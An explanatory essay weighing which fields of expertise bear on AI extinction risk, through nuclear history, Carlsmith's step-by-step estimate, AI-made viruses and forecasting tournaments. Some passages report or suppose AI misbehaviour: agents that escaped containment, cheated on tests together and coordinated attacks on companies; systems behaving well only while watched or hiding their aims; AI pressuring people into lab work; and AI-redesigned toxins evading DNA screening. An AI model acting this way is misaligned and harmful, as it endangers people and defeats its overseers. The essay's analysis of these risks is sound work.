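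AI researchers who warn of extinction resemble the chemists Rowland and Molina in knowing a lot about the supposed cause. But other chemists could measure the reactions Rowland and Molina described in a laboratory and look for the products in the atmosphere. Nobody can yet test claims about superintelligence in either way. Research on how existing AI systems behave when their goals conflict with people's instructions is a closer parallel to the chemists' work, because other researchers can repeat it.

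### Physicists and the bomb

Undark compared the AI scientists who signed the 2023 statement to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Oppenheimer and his colleagues faced a question about human extinction that they could answer with expertise from their own field.

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to start nuclear fusion in its nitrogen, and that the fusion could then spread around the world. Another physicist, Hans Bethe, calculated that this was extremely unlikely. A later report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller explained that the hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it. An outsider had good reason to trust physicists on this question, because the danger depended entirely on physics.

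The physicists still made serious mistakes about their own devices. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion equivalent to about 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it reached about 15 million because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. Radioactive fallout injured Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

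Some nuclear scientists also made predictions about politics. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago under the physicist James Franck warned the US government that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race, and that other countries could build a bomb within a few years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years, but it needed only four. The committee's forecast drew on its members' expertise, since they knew the basic physics was no secret. They had no comparable advantage in judging whether governments would later use the weapons against each other.

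The committee members said they did not presume to speak with authority on national and international policy, but they spoke anyway because they knew of a grave danger unknown to the rest of the world. People who work on unreleased AI models can give a similar reason for speaking. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) called it "reckless" to ignore them, but conceded that their vague warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise". In 1945, officials with access to the secret could examine the evidence because it concerned a specific weapon with calculable effects. Officials have much less to examine when the warning is a general fear about future systems.

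The physicists who best understood nuclear explosions also missed, for nearly 40 years, one of the most important ways nuclear war might threaten people everywhere. In 1982 two atmospheric chemists, Paul Crutzen and John Birks, proposed that smoke from burning cities and forests could block sunlight over much of the Earth. Scientists still disagree about how severe this "nuclear winter" would be.

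### Applying the comparison to reassurance

Anyone who uses the technician comparison to discount a researcher's warning of extinction must also discount a researcher's reassurance. The comparison rests on the idea that knowing how to build AI doesn't help someone predict whether it will kill everyone, and both researchers are making that prediction.

The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng wrote in a 2023 letter, *Existential Risk?*, that he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". Someone who rejects Hinton's warning because Hinton is only a computer scientist cannot then cite Ng as a counterargument. In RMIT's *Claiming AI can lead to human extinction is an overreaction*, Matt Duckham, a professor whom the university presents as an AI expert, calls it "simply absurd" to compare AI with the threats of climate change, war and pandemics, but ranking these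 dangers properly would require him to know about all four.

LeCun does not apply his advice on jobs consistently. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he says that reading about extinction has made some high-school students depressed, with "a profound effect on their psychology". He may be right, but this is a question for psychologists, and his expertise in neural networks does not help answer it.

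The test also applies to promises about AI. Ball complains that drug developers are incredulous at Hassabis's forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. Ball also needs to support his own confident claim that extinction is a fantasy, since he is neither an AI researcher nor a specialist in risk.

The same problem arose in 1958, when Teller argued publicly that fallout from nuclear tests did little harm and the chemist Linus Pauling argued that it would cause many birth defects and cancers. Geneticists and radiation biologists were the experts on how much harm small doses of radiation do. A listener who dismissed Pauling because he was a chemist had the same reason not to rely on Teller, a physicist, for reassurance.

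One good reason to treat warnings and reassurance differently is that someone who knows about only one of the steps leading to extinction can sometimes show that extinction is unlikely, but cannot show that it is likely. Davila Montenegro distinguishes between AI acquiring dangerous capabilities, people deploying it, the systems defeating safeguards, and humanity being eliminated. A series of steps cannot be more probable than its least probable step. If a researcher showed that one necessary step had a probability of only 1%, the probability of extinction could be no higher than 1%. Showing that a step had a probability of 90% would establish only that extinction was no more than 90% likely.

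Bethe ruled out a burning atmosphere in this way. LeCun reasons the same way about jobs when he argues that current AI is nowhere near able to replace most white-collar workers. If that is true, one can conclude without any economics that it won't replace them soon.

Most reassurance about extinction does not have this form. LeCun expects machines to surpass human intelligence eventually. His confidence depends on people keeping them under control, which depends on companies and governments as well as engineers. His testimony on this point is open to the same objection as Hinton's.

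A sceptic might reply that offering reassurance takes no expertise, because people should assume a new technology will not kill everyone until someone shows otherwise. Even if that is right, it gives LeCun's opinion no extra weight.

### Discounting testimony and answering an argument

Even if the comparison with the technician held perfectly, it would only give a listener reason to disregard a researcher's testimony. The listener would then return to their earlier estimate of the risk, not to zero. To lower their estimate further, they would need evidence that the danger is small.

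It is fair to question a speaker's qualifications when the speaker offers only an opinion. Hubinger gave no calculation for his estimate of more than 10%, and Ball is right to complain that few people asked how Hubinger had reached it. Fortune (2026) objected that a warning by Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, was vague and came with "no proof". Davila Montenegro suggests asking whether a researcher is reporting an experiment, extrapolating a trend or giving a personal probability. The speaker's qualifications matter most for a personal probability, because listeners have little else to judge it by.

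A speaker's degree matters much less when the speaker gives an argument. Krueger argues that humans' mental abilities let them outcompete other species for resources, driving many to extinction, and that AI systems could do the same to humans. Calling Krueger a technician does not answer this argument. A critic could reply that people design AI systems and can test them before release, which other species could not do with humans. A defender of Krueger's argument could respond that developers do not write a system's aims line by line, and that a capable system might behave well only while people are testing it.

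Marcus questions the expertise of people who warn of extinction, but he also asks how a superintelligence with a motive to harm people would kill everyone. The second challenge is more valuable because it would be just as good coming from someone with no qualifications. Ball goes further in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, saying that the real counterargument concerns how the industry has framed the debate, not the probabilities. But an industry could frame a debate to suit itself and still be building something dangerous.

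As Goldman noted, laypeople usually can't check an argument's technical premises. This makes it hard to follow the common advice to ignore credentials and judge the argument, even though the points above seem to support it. Readers also know that, whether or not they find the case for extinction convincing, some people with far more knowledge of AI have heard it and reached the opposite conclusion. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig argued that it is sometimes more rational to defer to experts than to think for oneself, because a layperson's own reasoning is more likely to go wrong.

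Hardwig's point is strongest when experts largely agree, as they do that burning fossil fuels warms the planet. When experts disagree as much as Hinton and LeCun do, a layperson who defers must still choose between them, and reading their arguments is one of the few ways to choose.

The subject also requires less specialised knowledge than climate physics does. Much of the argument about extinction uses ordinary reasoning about goals, power and competition, which an educated reader can follow. But an argument that is easy to follow can still be hard to evaluate. Philosophers, for example, understand each other's arguments about free will and have still disagreed about them for centuries.

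A more practical answer is to judge some parts of an argument and defer to experts on others. Davila Montenegro says that a credible forecast should state its assumptions and what observations would change it. A reader who knows no computer science can check whether a researcher has done this and whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions, then look for someone qualified to assess each assumption. For Krueger's analogy, a biologist could say how often one species has driven another to extinction by competing for resources, and people who train AI systems could assess whether training could produce a system that competes with people.

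## Which fields know about which part of the extinction question

Anyone who estimates the chance of extinction from AI has to answer at least five questions, and a different group of specialists has evidence on each.

| Question | Who has evidence | What they know | Where their evidence ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| How capable will AI systems become? | Machine-learning researchers | What present systems can do, and how fast they have improved | Whether progress will continue to systems far beyond people |
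| What aims will training give them? | Alignment researchers | How existing models behave when their goals conflict with instructions | Whether much stronger systems would behave the same way |
| Can people contain them? | Computer-security specialists and safety engineers | How attacks and accidents get past safeguards | Whether safeguards would hold against something more intelligent than their designers |
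| How could they kill everyone? | Virologists, epidemiologists, nuclear-weapons specialists | How deadly each method is and what it requires | Whether an AI system would try, and what new methods it might find |
| How would governments, companies and the public respond? | Political scientists, historians, economists, lawyers | How people reacted to earlier dangers | How people would react to a danger that plans against them |

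Nearly every entry in the last column concerns systems that nobody has built yet, but specialists can still help by showing which guesses are sensible. On aims, for example, some writers infer from instrumental convergence, a claim about most possible goals, that the systems people build will probably seek power. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, said in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris 2020) that this kind of reasoning often fails. Most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but engineers do not choose among them at random, so predicting what they will build requires knowing which designs the process favours.

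Training favours AI systems that do well on their developers' tests. A system with good aims would do well, but so would one that behaved well only while developers were watching. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) therefore lists, with good reason, a separate claim that some systems will have "situational awareness", meaning they will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Machine-learning researchers can look for this in existing models without taking a view on extinction.

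The July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents provides some evidence about containment. *Why some experts increasingly fear AI will take over* (Tidy, 2026) describes agents posting messages such as "OH MY GOD!" when they found one another. Tidy explains that the messages look eerily human because the agents were imitating the programmers and hackers in their training. He finds the goals in their reasoning logs far more troubling. Hundreds of agents cheated on tests together and coordinated attacks on several companies. A reader who doesn't know how models learn might easily worry about the messages instead. A computer-security specialist is better placed than LeCun to judge whether better-designed test environments would have contained the agents.

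### Multiplying the parts

Suppose someone makes the following estimates for this century, each on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened:

- a probability of 0.8 that AI systems become capable enough to overpower humanity
- 0.3 that some of them have aims that conflict with people's survival
- 0.3 that people fail to contain or stop those systems
- 0.2 that the systems then kill everyone

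0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0144, or about 1.4%

The numbers are invented. Out of 10,000 imagined futures, 8,000 would have such capable systems. Of those, 2,400 would also have the conflict of aims, 720 of these would also have the failure of containment, and 144 of these would end in extinction. The response of governments and companies isn't a separate step because it affects all four. For instance, a treaty might stop anyone from building the systems, and good public-health services might save some people at the last step.

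If an alignment researcher shows that the second probability should be 0.6, the total doubles to 2.9%. If a virologist shows instead that the last one should be 0.1, the total halves to 0.7%. Each correction changes the total proportionally, but neither specialist could have calculated the total without the other three factors. A machine-learning researcher who proved that the first step was certain would raise the total only to 1.8%, unless the greater capability also made the later steps more likely, as it probably would.

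Moderate uncertainty about each step produces very large uncertainty about the final probability. If each of the last three probabilities could be half or double the figure above, the final probability could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 11.5%.

People can also easily use the wrong number in the calculation. A security specialist may know how often present safeguards fail against present systems, but the third probability is about systems that can overpower humanity and have reason to, which no security specialist has ever dealt with.

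### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith published a longer calculation of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (April 2021). He worked at Open Philanthropy, which funded research on AI risk. He estimated the probability that by 2070 people will lose control of AI systems that seek power, causing an existential catastrophe. His figure therefore covers more than extinction. The last column below lists the fields best placed to check each step.

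| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith's estimate | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that beat the best humans at important tasks, make plans and understand power | 65% | Machine-learning researchers |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Economists |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | Alignment researchers |
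| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Security specialists, safety engineers, regulators |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Political scientists, military specialists |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Philosophers |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, still before the release of ChatGPT.

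His explanations show how much one person has to borrow or guess. He based his estimate for the first step on colleagues' research, expert opinion and his own forecast, and invited readers who disagreed to substitute their own numbers. For the fifth, he reasoned that $1 trillion of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and that people might well recover control after a disaster of that size. He had thought little about the last step, though it is the one most clearly within philosophy.

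Carlsmith also had to judge how societies respond to danger. He noted that nuclear accidents had reduced the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, that fewer countries had acquired nuclear weapons than he would have expected in 1950, and that people had avoided cloning humans. These are reasons to expect that governments would act after early AI disasters. He called part of this history only his impression, and he cited climate change as a reason for pessimism about international cooperation. A historian could test whether these cases are typical, but could not say how much time governments would have to act against an AI system.

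Carlsmith acknowledged that his numbers were imprecise. Using low and high guesses for each step, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. His report is more useful for showing where people disagree than for its 5% estimate.

### How multiplication can understate the risk

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make almost anything look unlikely, because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability. Ten steps at 90% each come to about 35%. Carlsmith acknowledges the problem and refers to Yudkowsky, who named it the "Multiple Stage Fallacy".

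A related mistake is estimating the probability of one step without assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Someone might think safeguards would fail 30% of the time against capable systems in general. But safeguards might fail 60% of the time if those systems were also hiding their aims. Using the 30% figure would then halve the total.

The calculation can also leave out other routes to the same disaster. Suppose there were three independent routes to extinction, each with a probability of 1.44%. The chance that at least one of them would happen is

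1 − (1 − 0.0144)³ ≈ 4.3%

Carlsmith admits that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his six steps did not. For example, scientists might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without a strong commercial incentive. He therefore treats the product of the steps' probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that does not fit the steps. He does not count dictators using obedient AI systems, a separate route to existential catastrophe.

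The method still has some use despite this objection because, as Carlsmith replies, some outcomes require many things to go wrong, and a single overall guess can hide this. He reworked the argument into three steps and again got about 5%, but admitted that the check was weak because he was used to the six-step version.

Because there may be several routes to extinction from AI, ruling out one weapon would remove only the routes that depend on it. Ruling out a single step would rule out extinction from AI entirely only if every route shared that step.

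### Who knows about AI-made viruses

Specialists argued publicly over one such weapon in 2026. That August, in *Here's how we're all going to die*, the economist Noah Smith (2026) imagined an angry teenager in 2029 asking an AI model without safeguards to design 100 deadly viruses and order them from a laboratory. Claus Wilke replied that he, unlike Smith, had designed viruses on a computer. Belshaw quotes Wilke at length in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*.

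Wilke argued that viruses generally face a trade-off between how easily they spread and how often they kill. Seasonal flu spreads easily because it infects the upper airways, while H5N1 bird flu infects the lower lungs, where it causes worse disease but spreads less. He saw no good reason to think AI could get around this trade-off without long and expensive experiments, and was "quite confident" that for at least a few decades nobody need worry about an AI-designed attack that killed millions. His knowledge of viruses supports his claim about the trade-off. His estimate of a few decades is partly a forecast of AI progress, which is harder to support, even though he also develops AI systems to design proteins.

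*How Likely is an AI Built Pandemic?* (Sinclair, 2026) reproduces a September post in which David Bellamy wrote that he might be the only person who had both trained a leading language model and made custom viruses in a laboratory. He accepted that a model could propose the genome of an infectious virus, but he saw laboratory work as the bottleneck. Cells and mice need time to grow, so a basic experiment takes several days, however intelligent the system that designed it. Results in mice also often fail to carry over to people, as drug developers know.

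Bellamy then imagined a fully automated laboratory that an AI system could run by itself. He had worked on building one and estimated that it would cost well over $100 million and be more advanced than any that exists. He did not see why anyone would build one to make dangerous viruses.

The most direct answer is Jason Kaelber's *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026), which names Bellamy and Wilke and says that their dismissiveness encourages complacency. Kaelber uses AI in bioengineering and studies how viruses jump between species, so his research overlaps heavily with biosecurity, though he is not a biosecurity specialist by title. His best evidence is that about one in 1,000 designs for proteins that attach to a chosen target succeeded in 2022, and about half did in 2025. A team whose designs usually work needs fewer experiments, so a small group can do what once took a large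 one. This reduces the bottleneck Bellamy describes but does not remove it.

Kaelber also rejects the idea that AI will soon invent a virus that ends civilisation. He says that AI cannot design a wholly new virus, and that anyone making one would still need materials from the biological supply chain. The three scientists therefore disagree much less about extinction than about smaller attacks. Kaelber worries most that moderately skilled people could alter existing viruses, and he thinks the best defence is being able to stop pandemics of known viruses.

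In some of the other disagreements, the two sides are discussing different things. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, say that synthesising a pathogen costs less than $100,000, a thousandth of Bellamy's figure. But they cite Canadian scientists who rebuilt an extinct poxvirus, while Bellamy was estimating the cost of a laboratory that could develop new viruses without people. They contradict him more directly on how much AI helps criminals. He says it gives them little more than a faster way to look things up, but Scharfman and Strahle report that AI models now outperform experts on tests of troubleshooting laboratory work.

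Bellamy also relies on companies that make DNA to refuse dangerous orders. The University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC) describes a Microsoft-led study in which AI tools redesigned known toxins so that common safety checks missed them. Toxins do not spread from person to person as viruses can, but the result is a reason to rely less on these checks.

Even a laboratory success can be hard for outsiders to interpret. Researchers have used AI to generate working bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that the team further trained a model on about 15,000 bacteriophage genomes, then gave it the beginnings of known ones to continue. Moulange described the resulting sequences as new. The pseudonymous writer eukaryote, who has an academic background in bacteriophages, thinks the novelty is exaggerated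 (*Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, 2026). Eukaryote compares the result to a model reading many copies of a famous poem and then producing a loose paraphrase when given the first line, but still wants this research to stop.

Bellamy's argument is strongest against a fast attack by someone working alone with a chatbot. It is weaker against the systems in Carlsmith's report, which would not need a fully automated laboratory because they could pay, persuade or threaten people to do the work. Slow experiments would delay such a system but might not stop it. The delay would also give people more time to notice, so intelligence services and the police could help judge whether it would save anyone. Even if Bellamy is right about viruses, AI might kill everyone in other ways, and his experience in a virus laboratory gives him no special authority on those.

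Guerra (2026) argues in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that governments should build several layers of defence before anyone shows that AI-made bioweapons work. She and Bellamy could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether to act that early, because the answer depends on how much precaution is justified.

### What safety engineers know

In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, the virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) dismisses invented stories about pathogens as "speculative historical fiction". But she also satirises AI companies by retelling their security failures as a series of leaks from virus laboratories. She argues that virologists work under institutional, local and national rules, while AI companies largely regulate themselves. Her experience is relevant on this subject because virologists have to keep dangerous things contained every day.

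Heidy Khlaaf makes a more general complaint. According to the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, she has led safety audits of systems from drones to large nuclear power plants, and led the safety evaluation of Codex, a code-writing model, at OpenAI. In *Computer Says Kill*, an episode of the podcast Computer Says Maybe about her work, the presenters summarise her argument that AI companies are redefining and shrinking an established field of expertise. On this view, the companies' "safety benchmarks", standard tests that produce a score, are meaningless at best and, at worst, proof that the models are not safe.

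Her criticism makes sense given how safety engineers work. Before approving the control software of a nuclear plant, they ask what the software must never do, how it could fail and how the rest of the plant would limit the damage. A high average score would not satisfy them, because one rare failure might cause a disaster. A model that refuses 99% of dangerous requests in a test still accepts one in 100, and someone who wants to misuse it can keep trying.

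Some AI safety researchers want to adopt these methods. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in other industries already use them. Writing out the whole argument makes its weak points easier for outsiders to find. The paper also describes the use of developers' own expertise as an advantage of safety cases. If Khlaaf is right that developers lack the relevant expertise, safety engineers from outside the companies would need to check the safety cases.

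Centre for Future Generations' *We have no science of safe AI* partly answers her by arguing that traditional safety standards are inadequate for AI. An engineer can list what a reactor's control system is supposed to do, but people use the same AI model to write software, give medical advice and plan military operations. More fundamentally, Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or to resist cleanup, whereas a system that sought power would work against the people trying to stop it. Safety engineers know a great deal about failures and accidents, but much less about intelligent opponents.

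Khlaaf's complaint is no evidence that extinction is unlikely. It is mainly about companies putting unreliable products into armies, economies and infrastructure.

### Jobs as a comparison

People can check predictions about AI's effect on employment much sooner. In May 2025, Amodei warned about entry-level jobs and said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In July 2026, his company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. Lichtenberg (2026) compared the two views in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*.

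McCrory noted that US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, which the Federal Reserve associates with full employment. But growth in other jobs could hide losses caused by AI, so he compared workers whose jobs include many tasks that people automate with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, against workers whose jobs include few such tasks. Unemployment had not risen in the first group relative to the second. Economists are trained to design comparisons like this, and this is the kind of help LeCun had in mind when he recommended them.

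Amodei could still be right. The five years in his prediction end in May 2030, while McCrory described the present and predicted only that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment over the following year. McCrory explained that AI is "stubbornly jagged", very good at some tasks and poor at others, so there is no occupation on the US Labor Department's list for which Claude handles all the tasks. An economist can measure this unevenness, but whether it will last depends on AI research, which Amodei knows more about. Neither man's field is enough to forecast employment in 2030.

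Amodei's own account of AI's effect on jobs had changed in the meantime. In May 2026 he suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, the remaining 10% could expand to fill a person's time. A month later he said that lasting job losses might be an "intrinsic property" of the technology.

New employment figures come out every month, so both men can find out fairly soon whether their forecasts are going wrong, and by mid-2030 the official statistics should show who was closer. For extinction, only the early steps provide this kind of feedback. Researchers can measure how capable AI systems become and how they behave, but they won't have regular data on the last step.

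### Who can combine the parts

Multiplying experts' estimates together only makes sense if the experts are assuming the same thing, which is hard to ensure. A virologist who calls an AI-made pandemic unlikely may have in mind a chatbot that helps a terrorist, while an AI safety researcher may be thinking of a system that runs companies and hires staff. Putting the virologist's number into the researcher's calculation would then give a meaningless result, even if both numbers are sensible.

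Anyone who combines the parts of the extinction question therefore needs enough interactional expertise in several fields to notice when two specialists use the same words to mean different things. They also need to be careful with probability and to have worked through the whole argument.

Lempel and colleagues said that, as of 2020, very few sceptical experts had written down point by point where they thought the case for AI disasters went wrong. They concluded that Garfinkel had probably examined the classic arguments as carefully as almost anyone in the world. He had studied physics, mathematics and philosophy, and had only just begun a doctorate in international relations. If someone at that stage could be among the most careful critics, most of the famous scientists who had dismissed or endorsed the arguments had not examined them closely.

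Philosophers such as Carlsmith are trained to find hidden assumptions, and generalist forecasters are used to combining evidence from many fields. But Carlsmith noted that the friends and colleagues he talked to most about AI risk were heavily selected for being worried about it.

A group with members from the right fields could cover more of the question than any individual. The Edinburgh Futures Institute criticised the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce for relying mainly on "technical experts". Such experts can help with capability, aims and containment, but a group of only technical experts would have to guess how an epidemic spreads or how rival governments behave in a crisis, and might not realise how much it was guessing.

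Whoever combines the estimates should be easier to correct if they publish each step, as Carlsmith did, because critics can then see which number they disagree with. For example, if a political scientist thinks 40% is too high for Carlsmith's fifth step and replaces it with 20%, the overall probability falls from about 5% to about 2.6%.

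## Whether anyone has shown skill at forecasting AI and its risks

Critics can correct an estimate once its steps are public, but only results can show whether the forecaster is skilled. Many people now have a track record of forecasting AI progress, but nobody has one on extinction. How useful the existing records are for judging extinction forecasts depends largely on whether skill at forecasting AI progress also helps people forecast its dangers.

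### When forecasters can learn

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that some signs reliably indicate what will happen, and people must be able to learn those signs through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. The two psychologists had expected to disagree, since Klein had spent years studying fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options, while Kahneman had built his career on showing how often intuition goes wrong.

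Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it, though at first they could not explain how. People who pick stocks or make long-term political forecasts do not meet the conditions. Kahneman and Klein say these people work in "zero-validity" environments, where outcomes are effectively unpredictable.

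Skill is also often narrower than a job title suggests. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and poor at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm. It leads to overconfidence, because people usually can't tell their own skilled judgments from their guesses.

AI researchers probably have fractionated expertise too. Someone who trains models can change the method and soon see whether the results improved, so years of this work should make them better at predicting what the next model will do. They get no such feedback on whether people could control a superintelligence, but they may feel just as sure of their answer.

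Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who thought he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and his predictions came true. With AI, a correct warning can look mistaken if a company responds by fixing the fault and the disaster doesn't happen.

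A calculation like Carlsmith's is more deliberate than the intuition Kahneman and Klein wrote about, but Carlsmith still had to rely on his own judgment at each of his six steps, with little feedback on most of them.

### Experts and generalists in politics

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, which made him wonder what the word "expert" meant (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He then collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. The experts were no more accurate about long-term political events than untrained newspaper readers.

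The experts Tetlock called foxes, who combined ideas from many sources, were more accurate than those he called hedgehogs, who explained everything with one big theory. But Kahneman and Klein concluded from his results that long-term political forecasting is impossible. To illustrate this, they ask readers to imagine the 20th century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

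Tetlock's later findings on short-term forecasts were more encouraging. In tournaments that a US intelligence research agency funded from 2011, a small share of volunteers were consistently more accurate than the rest, and they became the first superforecasters. Most were not specialists in the subjects they forecast. Their questions usually had answers within about a year, so they could learn from their mistakes.

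These findings carry over to AI only in part. A struggle between AI systems and humanity would involve governments and armies, which superforecasters have practice in predicting. They also tend to start from base rates (how often similar things have happened before), which makes them somewhat less likely to be swayed by vivid stories. But superintelligence has never existed, so forecasters can't learn from past cases as they can with elections and wars. Most extinction estimates also cover decades, and nobody has yet shown that superforecasters are accurate over such long periods. A generalist who knows a good deal about politics from following the news may also know very little about how developers train AI.

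### Scoring a forecast of extinction

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the probability of doom as a number that people make up when the subject gets too complicated. Forecasters have a standard way to test such numbers, which is to wait for the result and calculate a Brier score:

Brier score = (probability given − result)²

The result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an 80% chance of rain scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains, and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Judges average the scores over many questions because a single good score could be luck.

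Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% and another puts it at 3%.

| | Forecast of 0.38% | Forecast of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Score if humanity survives | 0.00001 | 0.0009 |
| Score if humanity dies out | 0.992 | 0.941 |

If humanity survives, the scores differ by only about 0.0009, which is about a ninth of the difference between giving 60% and 61% to an event that happens. If humanity dies out, the forecaster who said 3% has the better score, but nobody will be alive to calculate it.

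The likelihood ratio leads to the same conclusion. The forecaster who said 0.38% gave survival a 99.62% probability, and the other gave it 97%, a ratio of about 1.03. Someone who had considered the two equally credible should, on seeing humanity survive to 2100, be about 50.7% confident in the first. Scott Alexander makes this point without the arithmetic in *The Extinction Tournament*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

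Survival would be strong evidence against a forecaster who had been nearly certain of extinction. If someone had put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 99.9%, survival would favour the forecaster who said 0.38% by a ratio of about 1,000 to 1. So results can eventually discredit the most extreme pessimists, but they can't distinguish between the moderate estimates that most of the debate is about.

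Another test is whether a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that events they give a 3% chance happen about 3% of the time. Checking this takes hundreds of forecasts, so the forecasts have to be about other rare events, and the forecaster might not be equally good at judging extinction.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The tournament included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, explained them in writing and tried to persuade one another in teams.

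The organisers gave prizes for good arguments and accurate short-term forecasts. For distant events they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting each other's forecasts. This gives participants a reason to think hard about questions whose answers nobody can check. But it measures how well they predict opinions, so someone who shares the group's mistake can still do well.

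The tournament's definition of extinction was a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. A catastrophe was an event that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median forecasts for 2100, including the all-cause figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, were:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
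| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The 3% and 12% that PauseAI cites are the AI experts' medians in this tournament. The 6% covers all causes, including AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases, so anyone who quotes it as the risk from AI gives twice the experts' 3%.

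The groups still disagreed after months of discussion. Astral Codex Ten points out that they mostly agreed where there were past data, as on global warming or how often the World Health Organization declares emergencies. They disagreed about things that had never happened, such as an AI catastrophe. This is roughly what one would expect from Kahneman and Klein's conditions.

The groups' disagreement was not mainly about whether AI would become powerful. The organisers asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people, would exist by 2070. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the probability of extinction rose from 0.38% to only 1%.

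Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that he "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning" among the experts. He thought the organisers had chosen people with some respectable publication on one of the risks, and that he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met. He also complained that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions, and that many superforecasters dismissed recent AI progress as hype without looking closely.

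McCluskey's account is a good reason not to describe the 3% as the opinion of people who build AI. It doesn't show that machine-learning researchers were absent, though, because he dealt with only a small fraction of the 169 participants.

### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

In April and May 2023 the Institute tried again with fewer people and only one subject, AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement. Open Philanthropy also funded the project.

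At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. After eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The sceptics had typically spent 80 hours on the project and the worried participants 31. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about opinion in general, but its persistence is more informative. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they still disagreed.

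Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. They disagreed about four later questions:

- how long AI would take to go far beyond people in every relevant field
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether killing everyone would still be difficult for an advanced AI system
- how well society would respond to the danger

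The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The groups' forecasts were much closer on whether AI would do severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years, such as causing extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. The worried participants put the chance at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

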